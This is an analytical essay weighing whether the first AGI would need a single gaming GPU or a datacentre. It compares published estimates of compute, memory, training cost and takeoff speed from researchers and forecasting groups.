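Byrnes's 75% estimate applies three years after the method is widely known. It assumes that somebody has found the method, so it is not a 75% forecast that AGI will arrive on gaming PCs. It also does not cover training. The estimate relies on the limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, which is close to the card's speed, and on a guess that the card has enough memory to hold what an adult knows.

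Byrnes mainly worries that researchers will miss one of the brain's ways of saving computation. He also thinks he may have misjudged how much memory an AGI needs, and that there may be problems nobody has thought of. Researchers might also find an algorithm that works but has many unnecessary parts. Something like this happened with attention, the central mechanism of today's language models, which researchers first combined with several other components that turned out to be unnecessary. Byrnes thinks three years would probably be long enough for someone to notice the excess and remove it.

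He lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell criticised a draft, and left them unchanged in June 2024 after correcting two mistakes about memory. The 75% is a personal judgement, partly about what programmers can do. Someone could accept everything he says about the brain and still doubt that programmers would match its efficiency within three years.

### Yudkowsky's 286 and Christiano's crow

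Yudkowsky goes much further. He claims that a superintelligent programmer could build a mind that runs on a 286, and that human programmers could build one that runs on a 1995 home computer. He thinks the mind on the 286 could even run at human speed, though "it might possibly have less fine motor control".

The 286's 16 megabytes of memory would hold about 16 million letters of plain text. Byrnes suspects that a mind needs more stored knowledge than that to cope with a world this complicated. A program can sometimes derive a fact instead of storing it, but he thinks the 286 is too slow for that to help much. The memory objection also applies to the 1995 computer. Home computers that year usually came with 8 or 16 megabytes of memory, although their hard disks held several hundred more.

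The 286 was also slow. Intel's fastest version ran at 12.5 megahertz, so it could carry out at most 12.5 million instructions a second, an eightieth of Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. To process video of 320 by 240 pixels at 25 frames a second, it would have about six clock ticks for each pixel, fewer than it needs for one multiplication. A clever program could ignore most of the pixels, much as people see sharply only at the centre of their view, so the claim is hard to refute outright, but there is no recorded evidence for it.

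In a transcript from Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky says he has specific ideas about how to get AGI without just enlarging current networks, and that these ideas lead him to reject estimates based on the size of the brain. He singles out an estimate that assumes a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained for 10^13 steps at 10^16 operations per step, or 10^29 operations in total. He won't describe his ideas because they would help people build a dangerous machine if they were correct and would prove nothing if they were wrong. Withholding them may be responsible, but it means nobody else can check his argument.

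In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" is enough to play chess much better than any human, though people once thought the game drew on the whole of human intelligence. He thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at those too.

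Byrnes checked the insect claim and found it plausible. He guesses that a network like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. But AlphaZero runs its network on many positions before each move, so its parameter count understates the work it does. The rules of chess are also simple enough that a program can practise on a perfect copy of the game, while a scientist has no such copy of the world. Christiano himself said that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, and that nobody knew how much better.

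The history of chess programs also bears on whether an AGI that runs on one GPU would come before one that needs a datacentre. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used brute force on special hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that it ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, or 3% of what he allowed for a whole human brain. Chess programs that needed far less computing power came later.

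### Training on one card

Byrnes also guesses that one gaming card would be enough for training, which is a bolder claim than his 75% estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so training would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took.

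He also expects training to last a couple of weeks. If one card only just keeps up with one brain, getting through twenty years, or 1,040 weeks, in two weeks would take 520 cards working in parallel. That is still only about a thousandth of the number of chips that Musk reported at Colossus 2.

Byrnes partly addresses this in a footnote, where he says that a researcher with only one consumer GPU might need "many months", but that he expects people to use "ten H100s or whatever". He assumes that the AGI would grow up at least 100 times faster than a person, because it could run faster than a brain, have many experiences in parallel and skip the parts of a human life that teach it little. A hundredfold speedup would cut 20 years to about ten weeks. Cutting it to two weeks would take a speedup of about 520-fold, well above his minimum.

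Whether the figures are consistent depends on how much computing power one copy needs and how fast the chips actually run. The table shows how long 20 years of experience would take at peak speed under three estimates of the computing power needed: Byrnes's upper bound, the rate implied by 2 × 10^22 FLOP over 20 years, and the result of his preferred inputs.

| Running cost of one copy | RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Gaming card at 10^15 low-precision operations a second | Ten H100s at low precision |
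|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 24 years | 2 years | 5 weeks |
| 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 8 years | 8 months | 12 days |
| 10^11 FLOP/s | 9 days | 18 hours | 1 hour |

In the middle row, "many months" on one card, two weeks on ten H100s and a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute are consistent if the chips can use low-precision numbers at close to full speed. At ordinary precision, the same training would take one RTX 4090 about eight years. If Cannell is right that a brain-like algorithm would waste most of a GPU's arithmetic on zeros, all the times in the table are too short.

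Even ten datacentre chips would be cheap to rent. In 2023 Byrnes noted that eight A100s, the generation before the H100, rented for under $10 an hour. Two weeks at that rate would cost less than $3,400. So in his view, "one GPU" is shorthand for an amount of hardware that a hobbyist could afford.

Experience may also be hard to divide among chips. If 520 copies each run for two weeks, none gets an adult's worth of experience on its own, so they would have to keep pooling what they learn. Companies already do this with language models by combining the corrections from thousands of chips at every training step. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to allow something similar, but nobody can test that before the algorithm exists. Alternatively, one copy could run 520 times as fast as a person. It could read, do mathematics or practise in a simulation at that speed, but it could not hurry the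 people it talked to or the customers of a company it was learning to run.

The thousandfold saving has little direct support. Byrnes points out that different kinds of network, such as transformers and the older LSTMs, already improve at different rates as compute grows. This shows that a new method could make better use of compute, but not that it would be a thousand times better. The rest of his case comes from his views on what the brain computes, and he says he won't defend the training estimate in the essay. His best evidence is that a person becomes a competent adult in 20 years.

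### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of research starts when the method first does something impressive. He expects most of the work to come before that. Until then, he says, the method might be as obscure as probabilistic programming is today, with some enthusiasts and a few niche uses.

Byrnes's reason is that language models became useful early by copying what people already know, whereas a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. He expects language models to struggle to get much beyond that knowledge. By the time a brain-like AI could do any intellectual work that they can't, it would already have overcome every obstacle he can imagine between it and superintelligence. It would then need only some tidying up and more training.

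The estimate fits Byrnes's guess that this transition will take between zero and two years, since 15 people working for two years make 30 person-years. It also depends on training being fast. In two years, a team could do about 50 two-week training runs one after another, but only three if each took eight months on a single GPU. Byrnes answers that nobody would wait for a long run when they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster.

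Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the comparison with AlphaZero in the comments on the essay. He points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and that those that drew on human games and rules of thumb got quite close to the best players. He expects researchers to combine a new method with imitation of humans in the same way, which would make it useful sooner, while it was still fairly weak. Yudkowsky has partly conceded this point. He told Ngo that the gap between an ordinary mind and Einstein's now looks a little wider to him, because the Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

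Greenblatt seems right about what people would try, since companies would have good reason to combine a promising new method with the language models they already own. It is less clear whether the combination would work, and if it didn't, Byrnes's estimate could still hold.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes responds to an objection he associates with Christiano, that if an algorithm this valuable existed and needed so little hardware, someone should have found it by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge potential profits, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which people could arguably have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carries a million-dollar prize. Nobody has proved it, though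 the proof may turn out to be short.

The suitcase is a weak example because few people were trying to improve it, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to improve AI. Many mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody knows how long the proof is, so their failure can't show that simple ideas stay hidden. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, is a better example. Byrnes says it confused people for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

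Byrnes's most dramatic example is the nuclear chain reaction. It could not have come much earlier because it required advances in nuclear physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may similarly require some missing piece of understanding. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman cites AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in records of technological progress, where nuclear weapons were among the most extreme cases. So jumps of this size do happen, but they are too rare to expect one without a specific reason.

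Byrnes thinks the cortex supplies that reason. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what its layers do, and the simulations built on those theories do nothing useful. Yet the cortex works, so there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that nobody understands yet. This is a good answer to the objection as stated. The recency of fast hardware also supports him a little, because the small groups he expects to make the discovery have had chips as fast as the RTX 4090 only since about 2022. But decades of failure also suggest that the algorithm is hard to find, and Byrnes gives a loose guess of 5 to 25 years.

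Greenblatt thinks a stronger form of the objection is that people will have and use a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one. Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind that he can't think of anything that would let the worse version do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could do this. An early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and he expects closing this gap to take a long time. Byrnes expects it to happen quickly, because once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details.

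Greenblatt expects someone with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Deep Blue is a small piece of evidence for this view, since efficient chess programs came after the brute-force one. If the first AGI needed 1,000 times the training compute in the middle row of the table, training it in the same 12 days would take 10,000 H100s instead of ten.

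## The case for a datacentre

Most arguments for a datacentre, like Greenblatt's, are about the first system, whose builders would have an inefficient method and more chips than anyone else. These arguments are consistent with someone later doing the same thing with fewer chips.

### The record of the largest training runs

Since 2020, the companies with the best AI systems have also been among those that used the most computation for training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One RTX 4090 at full speed would take 190,000 years to do that much computation, while Colossus 2 would in theory take about two days.

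Datacentres have grown almost as fast. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site in Nebraska with the computing power of 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It also finds that training runs get longer by a factor of 1.4 each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.6-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute, although the figures cover different periods. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now.

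Public information about training compute is scarcest for the newest systems. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, as "Speculative". There may be no public estimate for the closed models of 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped Epoch's index of AI capabilities in November 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the best current systems also had the largest training runs.

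Among older models, size does not exactly predict ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. But Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A datacentre's owner can also use it to try thousands of training recipes, which would give the owner an advantage even if the winning recipe needed fairly little compute.

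Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch, argued in 2023 that AI researchers had repeatedly looked for the right theory of intelligence, only to see simple methods succeed once computing became cheap enough. A critic replied that aircraft had to wait for light, powerful engines, but the Wright brothers still beat several inventors who had concentrated on engine power. Samuel Langley's failed aircraft of 1903 had an engine of about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights flew that year with about 12. Similarly, AGI may require cheap computing, but the first to build it may not be whoever has the most computing power.

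Still, nobody with a small cluster has overtaken the large ones in these six years, which is fairly good evidence that the current method needs a large cluster. If AGI comes from extending that method, its first builder will need one of the world's largest clusters. We can't infer from the trend what a different method would need. Record amounts of training compute also quickly become common. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and by extrapolation there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

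Training compute also cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that companies will reach that length around 2027. A nine-month run on all of Colossus 2, at a third of its peak speed, would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 45 times as much as Grok 4's training. Once runs reach the nine-month limit, growth has to come from more and better chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the leading developers can keep up their pace only by taking a larger share of those chips.

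The leading AI developers have some room to increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Suppose two of them together hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and could then grow only as fast as the chip industry. If AGI needed more compute than this, they would have to wait longer for better algorithms, and smaller developers would have time to catch up on hardware.

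### Why a wasteful method might succeed first

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over how suddenly AGI would arrive. Christiano suggested measuring progress by the compute a task requires, because almost any task takes a lot of compute at first and less later. If that is true of AGI, it should first appear on the largest machine available, as soon as an inefficient method becomes just good enough to work there. By the time the method is efficient enough for a smaller machine, somebody with a larger one will already have succeeded.

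An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose training an AGI takes 10^30 FLOP now, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. Suppose also that the largest training run uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what Grok 4's figure would become after 17 months of Epoch's trend, and that this grows fivefold a year. The largest run would reach the requirement after 2.3 years, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, would get there a year later. An RTX 4090 does 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so its owner would have to wait 26 years longer than the leader for the algorithms to improve enough.

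The argument depends on developers already using about as much hardware as they can get. If they left most of it idle, one of them could leap ahead by using it. Barnett thought this implausible in 2023, since every company had a reason to push scale as far as possible. The evidence from 2026 supports him. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30%.

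Barnett also doubted that a new idea could put one AI far ahead of the rest of the world, just as he doubted that a sudden purchase could. He thought this would require the effective compute of the largest training run, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, to grow more than 10,000-fold within a year. He pointed out that many famous breakthroughs came when few people worked on AI, or look smaller when measured, and that others had precursors that lacked only the hardware to show how well they worked.

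Christiano made a more economic argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He wrote that if somebody can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then half as much would have been worth raising six months earlier, because it would have bought a weaker AGI that still transformed the world and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Investors would therefore fund each step on the way, and by the final step the industry would already be spending as much as it could.

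In the transcript from Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that a design with 95% of the right ideas may have almost none of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons releases the next, so the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows without limit at 1.001. He accepts that weaker AIs would come before AGI, perhaps only by hours, but does not accept that they would be worth much to investors.

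He also doubted that the money would go to the project that mattered. The Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on vehicles, and the first atomic pile was a small project compared with military research as a whole. Likewise, companies could put a trillion dollars into AI while the decisive system was a "weird prototype off to one side". Christiano agreed that a single project can go from useless to impressive when somebody finds a missing trick, but he did not expect this of the leading projects, which have already found the easy improvements. He conceded that a newcomer might have a method that improved faster, but he bet that people would adopt it while it was still slightly worse than the old one.

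They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Yudkowsky counted it as a break in the trend, made by about 15 people with access to Google's own AI chips. Christiano said that a jump like this happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had written the best earlier programs, and that it amounts to a few years of normal progress. He expected no room for such a jump in AI as a whole once the industry had invested trillions.

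Events since have favoured Christiano on investment. In 2021 he put research spending at roughly $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for hardware, and expected it to reach trillions before AGI. Yudkowsky said his own view more or less ruled this out. Epoch estimated that by May 2026 spending on AI chips and datacentres was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that the largest cloud companies were increasing theirs by a steady 70% annually. Revenue is much further from the trillions Christiano had in mind. Anthropic's was reportedly near $45 billion a year that month. But by the end of the exchange Yudkowsky had allowed that a trillion dollars might go into the wrong methods, so we can't tell from the spending alone who was right about AGI.

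Even if Yudkowsky is right that AGI will come from an unfashionable method, the first one might still fill a datacentre. His own example is somebody who spends $1 billion on compute for the right path before anybody else has spent $100 million on it. At the 2023 rental price that Byrnes quotes, $1 billion would rent about 90,000 A100s for a year.

Byrnes's reply to the timing argument supports small hardware more directly. The argument assumes that AGI will come from one method that slowly needs less compute, whereas he expects a new method that improves at its own rate as compute grows. Most tinkering happens on small machines, so such a method could first succeed on one. If training takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as he guesses, Colossus 2 could finish in about seven seconds, and thousands of much smaller clusters could also do it.

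This is a good answer if the method remains unimpressive until it is nearly finished, as Byrnes expects. If it shows promise earlier, a large company could copy it and run it on existing chips within weeks. The first AGI might then appear in a datacentre even though it didn't need one. Large companies also run small experiments, and their research budgets suggest they run many. But more than half of the world's AI computing power was outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Much of that is used to recommend videos, serve customers or run other companies' models, but even a small part of it would be enough for thousands of groups like those Byrnes has in mind.

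The timing argument implies that the need for a datacentre would not last, because it assumes that algorithms need steadily less compute, and this trend would continue after the first success. In the example above, the leader's advantage over a company with a tenth of the hardware lasts one year. How long it would take to get down to one GPU depends on how fast algorithms improve.

### Forecasts that treat compute as the main input

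Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, turned this way of thinking into a mathematical model in 2023. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts by estimating how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train an AI that could do every mental task people are paid for. His central estimate is 10^36 FLOP, based partly on Cotra's biological anchors. An AI that could do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP.

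The model then tracks effective compute each year. A run of 10^28 FLOP with algorithms 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^31. Rising investment, better chips and better algorithms increase effective compute. As it grows from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP, the share of tasks AI can do rises from 20% to 100%, provided there are also enough chips to run the trained AIs.

In the model, automation speeds up further automation, because some of the automated tasks are in AI research and chip design. When AI takes over half the work of a research team, the people move to the other half and the team gets more done. The tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gain at first. As fewer of those tasks remain, algorithms and chips improve faster, effective compute grows faster, and the last tasks are automated in quick succession. Davidson gave about even odds that going from 20% to 100% automation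 would take less than three years.

His requirement of 10^36 FLOP is about 40 million times the compute of the nine-month run on Colossus 2, and better algorithms and bigger clusters would have to make up the difference. Other users of the model have put in much lower requirements. One version with a median of 10^31 FLOP, only about 400 times the Colossus 2 run, gave a median date of 2033 or 2034 for full automation. Barnett's own estimate was centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and he thought it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

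Davidson's model is useful for working out how fast AI would advance if AGI required a given amount of compute. It offers no independent evidence for that amount, because the user supplies it. It also treats better algorithms as steadily reducing the same requirement. Byrnes's compact algorithm does not obviously fit such a model, since the algorithms of 2020 might never produce what he describes, however much compute they used.

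*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a more recent model of progress. It uses a measure from the AI testing organisation METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes about half the time. Both the time horizon and training compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The model assumes that compute makes systems more capable directly, and that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Time horizons therefore grow in proportion to compute, and a shortage of chips would slow both the direct gains and the improvement in algorithms.

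That would make large clusters important even for someone hoping to find an efficient algorithm. But Whitfill and colleagues chose assumptions that rule out a runaway in which AIs keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. The two quantities also grew steadily over the same six years, so their growth alone doesn't show which one drove the other, or whether researchers' skill and numbers drove both.

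The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes that companies will develop AGI using very large datacentres. Its fictional leading company builds datacentres that can train a model with 10^28 FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in about four months at a third of its peak speed. Romeo Dean's accompanying compute forecast projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, with the leading company holding 15% to 20% of them.

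Dean's forecast of the chip stock has held up well so far. His rate implied about 19 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. To reach 15 to 20 million two years later, its stock would have to grow 3 to 3.5 times a year, slightly slower than the fourfold growth Epoch found for 2024 and 2025. These figures don't show whether the forecast is also right about what the hardware will do.

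The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new model has separate inputs for training compute, experiment compute, and the work of human and AI researchers. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model did, mainly because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. The project still uses the trend in time horizons to relate ability to effective compute. Both models describe a company with a huge stock of chips, and neither tests whether a developer without one could reach the same ability another way.

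### A country of geniuses in a datacentre

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the datacentre view its best-known phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

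Amodei argues that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. After training, the company can therefore use the same chips to run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said the number of copies matched the cluster sizes then projected for about 2027.

Amodei's phrase describes a datacentre full of AGIs, not the hardware one AGI needs. If two million copies shared Colossus 2, each would have less than one H100's worth of computing power. His prediction is therefore compatible with a single copy needing only a few chips, or even one.

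## Whether memory sets the number of GPUs

Even if Byrnes and Cannell agreed that running an AGI takes 10^14 FLOP/s, they would still disagree about the number of GPUs by a factor of about a thousand, because the GPUs also have to store what the AGI knows. Cannell estimates the memory this requires from the number of synapses in the brain, while Byrnes estimates it from how much an adult has learned.

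### Counting synapses

If a program stores the strength of each of the brain's 10^14 synapses in one byte, it needs 100 terabytes (TB) of memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 GB, so storing the strengths would take 1,250 H100s, or about 4,200 RTX 4090s. Cannell reaches a similar number, about 1,000 GPUs, in *Brain Efficiency*. He writes that one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed.

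One byte, or eight bits, may be more than each synapse needs. Cannell cites measurements that put the precision of a synapse at about five bits, which would reduce the total to 62.5 TB. Chips have also gained memory since 2021. AMD's MI355X has 288 GB, so about 350 of them could hold the full 100 TB.

Memory also limits speed. A GPU stores weights in one place and does arithmetic in another, so it has to fetch each weight before using it. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. A synapse avoids it by storing its strength and applying it in the same spot. When a GPU runs a single mind, it uses each weight only once per fetch. Cannell therefore allows for fetching one byte per FLOP, or 10^14 bytes a second. His figure of 100 RTX 4090s comes from this rate, but those cards would hold only 2.4 TB, so on his figures the amount of memory matters more than its speed.

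### Counting what a person knows

Byrnes starts from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at four bytes each. He guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 GB with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much knowledge as any person about the subjects it covers, from grammar to celebrity gossip, so a person's knowledge of them would take up about 1 GB. Since he assigns a tenth of the cortex to this kind of knowledge, the whole cortex comes to about 10 GB. As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 GB, though he thinks that rate may be too high.

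This is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes the difference partly to repetition. Each patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas a program can learn this once and apply it to the whole image. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

The factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person is little more than a guess. Without it, the estimate would be 1 TB, which is far too much for a gaming card but still only a hundredth of what the synapse count implies. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that Byrnes assumes a language model from 2022 already stored everything that human-level language requires. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain. He believes that programs for recognising speech or controlling robots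 can each shrink to less than 1 GB, and that people do better than AIs mainly at figuring out things they don't yet know. His question is fair, but figuring things out may itself take a lot of memory.

### The correction of June 2024

If everything an adult knows fits in 10 GB, an RTX 4090 could read it all 100 times a second. But in June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks the books would come to about 3 GB of compressed text, or possibly much more, since Peek could also memorise phone books. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so it couldn't hold 100 GB, and even if it could, it would only be able to read it all ten times a second.

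Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. He says in a footnote that the change matters little because he had already left himself "a bunch of wiggle room". That is a good answer about bandwidth, because ten readings a second still allows three for every 0.3-second thought, and people seem to use only a small part of their memory at a time. Byrnes gives the example of a man who doesn't see that a painting resembles an old drawing of him until a friend mentions the drawing. If his brain had checked every memory several times a second, he wouldn't have needed the hint.

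Byrnes's original estimate of 10 GB fitted within the 16 GB he assumed for the card, but 100 GB would need five RTX 4090s. Compression can't reduce the memory needed, because his figure is for information that has already been compressed as far as possible.

The estimate could still be right, because it is for a whole gaming PC, not only its graphics card. A high-end PC can have 128 GB of ordinary memory, which can send the card about 32 GB a second. In the time of one thought, the card could fetch about 10 GB, or an eighth of the 76 GB that doesn't fit on it. This may be enough if most memories stay dormant, as Byrnes expects. Most people also remember far less than Peek did. But the estimate now depends on how an unknown algorithm uses its memory, which didn't matter at 10 GB because everything fitted on the card.

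Short-term memory could take up more space than Byrnes allows. He suggests that a program would need little space to record how recently each of the cortex's 20 billion neurons fired. Even at one byte per neuron, the record would take up 20 GB, twice his original estimate for everything a person knows. He could shrink the record by treating each minicolumn as one unit.

### Room to learn

Byrnes also admitted in June 2024 that he had confused useful stored information with storage capacity. A language model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single word has enormous capacity but holds almost no information. He now thinks spare capacity is important for learning. He suggests that the cortex keeps track of a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why engineers get better results by training a large network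 and then compressing it than by training a small one.

The usual way of training a network also needs extra memory because it stores more than the weights. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 12 bytes for each parameter: two for the weight, two for the latest correction to it, and eight for running averages of past corrections. A trained network can run on two bytes per parameter, or half a byte if engineers round each weight to four bits. Training therefore takes 6 to 24 times as much memory as running, not counting the intermediate results that the network has to keep while it works.

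| What the machine stores | Memory | GPUs with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses, 12 bytes each, for ordinary training | 1,200 TB | 15,000 |
| 10^14 synapses, one byte each | 100 TB | 1,250 |
| 10^14 synapses, five bits each | 62.5 TB | about 780 |
| What an adult knows, Byrnes's corrected limit | 100 GB | 2 |
| What an adult knows, Byrnes's first limit | 10 GB | 1 |

An AGI can't simply discard its spare capacity after training, because it has to keep learning. Byrnes agrees that this is "absolutely critical", but he guesses that unlikely ideas matter for less than 1% of the signals passing through synapses, and that a compact store could handle the rest.

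This would let the system keep its spare capacity in slower storage. At the prices Yuan and colleagues give, 100 TB costs about $2 million as GPU memory and about $10,000 on solid-state drives, though gaming PCs rarely have that much storage. If 1% of 10^13 signals a second each needed one byte from the drives, the GPU would have to receive 100 GB a second, about three times what its link can carry. A good programmer might close a gap that small, though drives fetch scattered bytes much more slowly than long runs of data.

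Cannell thinks a compact store has another drawback, because compressed information takes more computation to use. In his example, a small neural network can hold a whole three-dimensional scene, but a computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of one point. A large table takes up far more space, but the computer can go almost directly to the right entry. He thinks the brain is like the table. Byrnes doubts this because GPT-3 is compact and, by his estimate, needs no more computation per thought than the brain's language areas.

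### What today's models need

Companies now make a similar trade between memory and computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anybody download the weights of its V4-Pro model. According to Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of the network is split into separate blocks and each token passes through only a few. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data the chips must fetch. The machine still has to hold all the blocks in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

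DeepSeek's design is decent evidence for Cannell's view that a large memory can be more efficient than a small one if only a little of it is used at a time. It doesn't show that an AGI would need anywhere near 100 TB.

Quantisation, or storing each weight in fewer bits, reduces the memory a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, V4-Pro would need 3.2 TB, or 23 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The published version mixes four-bit weights with more precise ones and takes about 960 GB. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, describes a setup with eight H200s.

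Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB. Six chips with 288 GB of memory each could barely hold it, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). The cloud company Northflank says this is a target for production use and that Moonshot hasn't published a minimum. The number of chips needed depends partly on how many people use the model at once and how much text it has to hold in memory for each of them.

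Engineers can shrink models further with some loss of quality. The previous model, Kimi K2.6, takes about 555 GB, which leaves four H200s with almost no room for the text they are processing. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* is a version reduced to 422 GB by merging some of the model's experts, but according to its description, the full model is the better choice for anyone with enough memory. So the largest open models need between a handful and a few dozen chips. They are not AGIs, and they store far more facts than any person knows, so we can't infer from them how many chips a machine that learns like a person would need.

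### One mind or ten thousand

A chip that has fetched a weight can use it for many copies of a model before fetching the next. Companies use this method, called batching, to serve many users from one set of weights. A machine with enough memory for one brain-sized mind could therefore probably run many. If 1,000 GPUs each do 10^15 dense operations a second, they can do enough arithmetic for 10,000 copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each.

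Cannell expects about 1,000 copies, which allows 10^15 FLOP/s for each. He estimates that reading the weights of a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. If 1,000 copies shared each reading, each copy's share would be 300 watts. Sharing would also reduce the rent per copy. At the 2023 price that Byrnes quotes, 1,250 GPUs cost about $1,600 an hour, which is a lot for one worker but comes to $1.60 each for 1,000.

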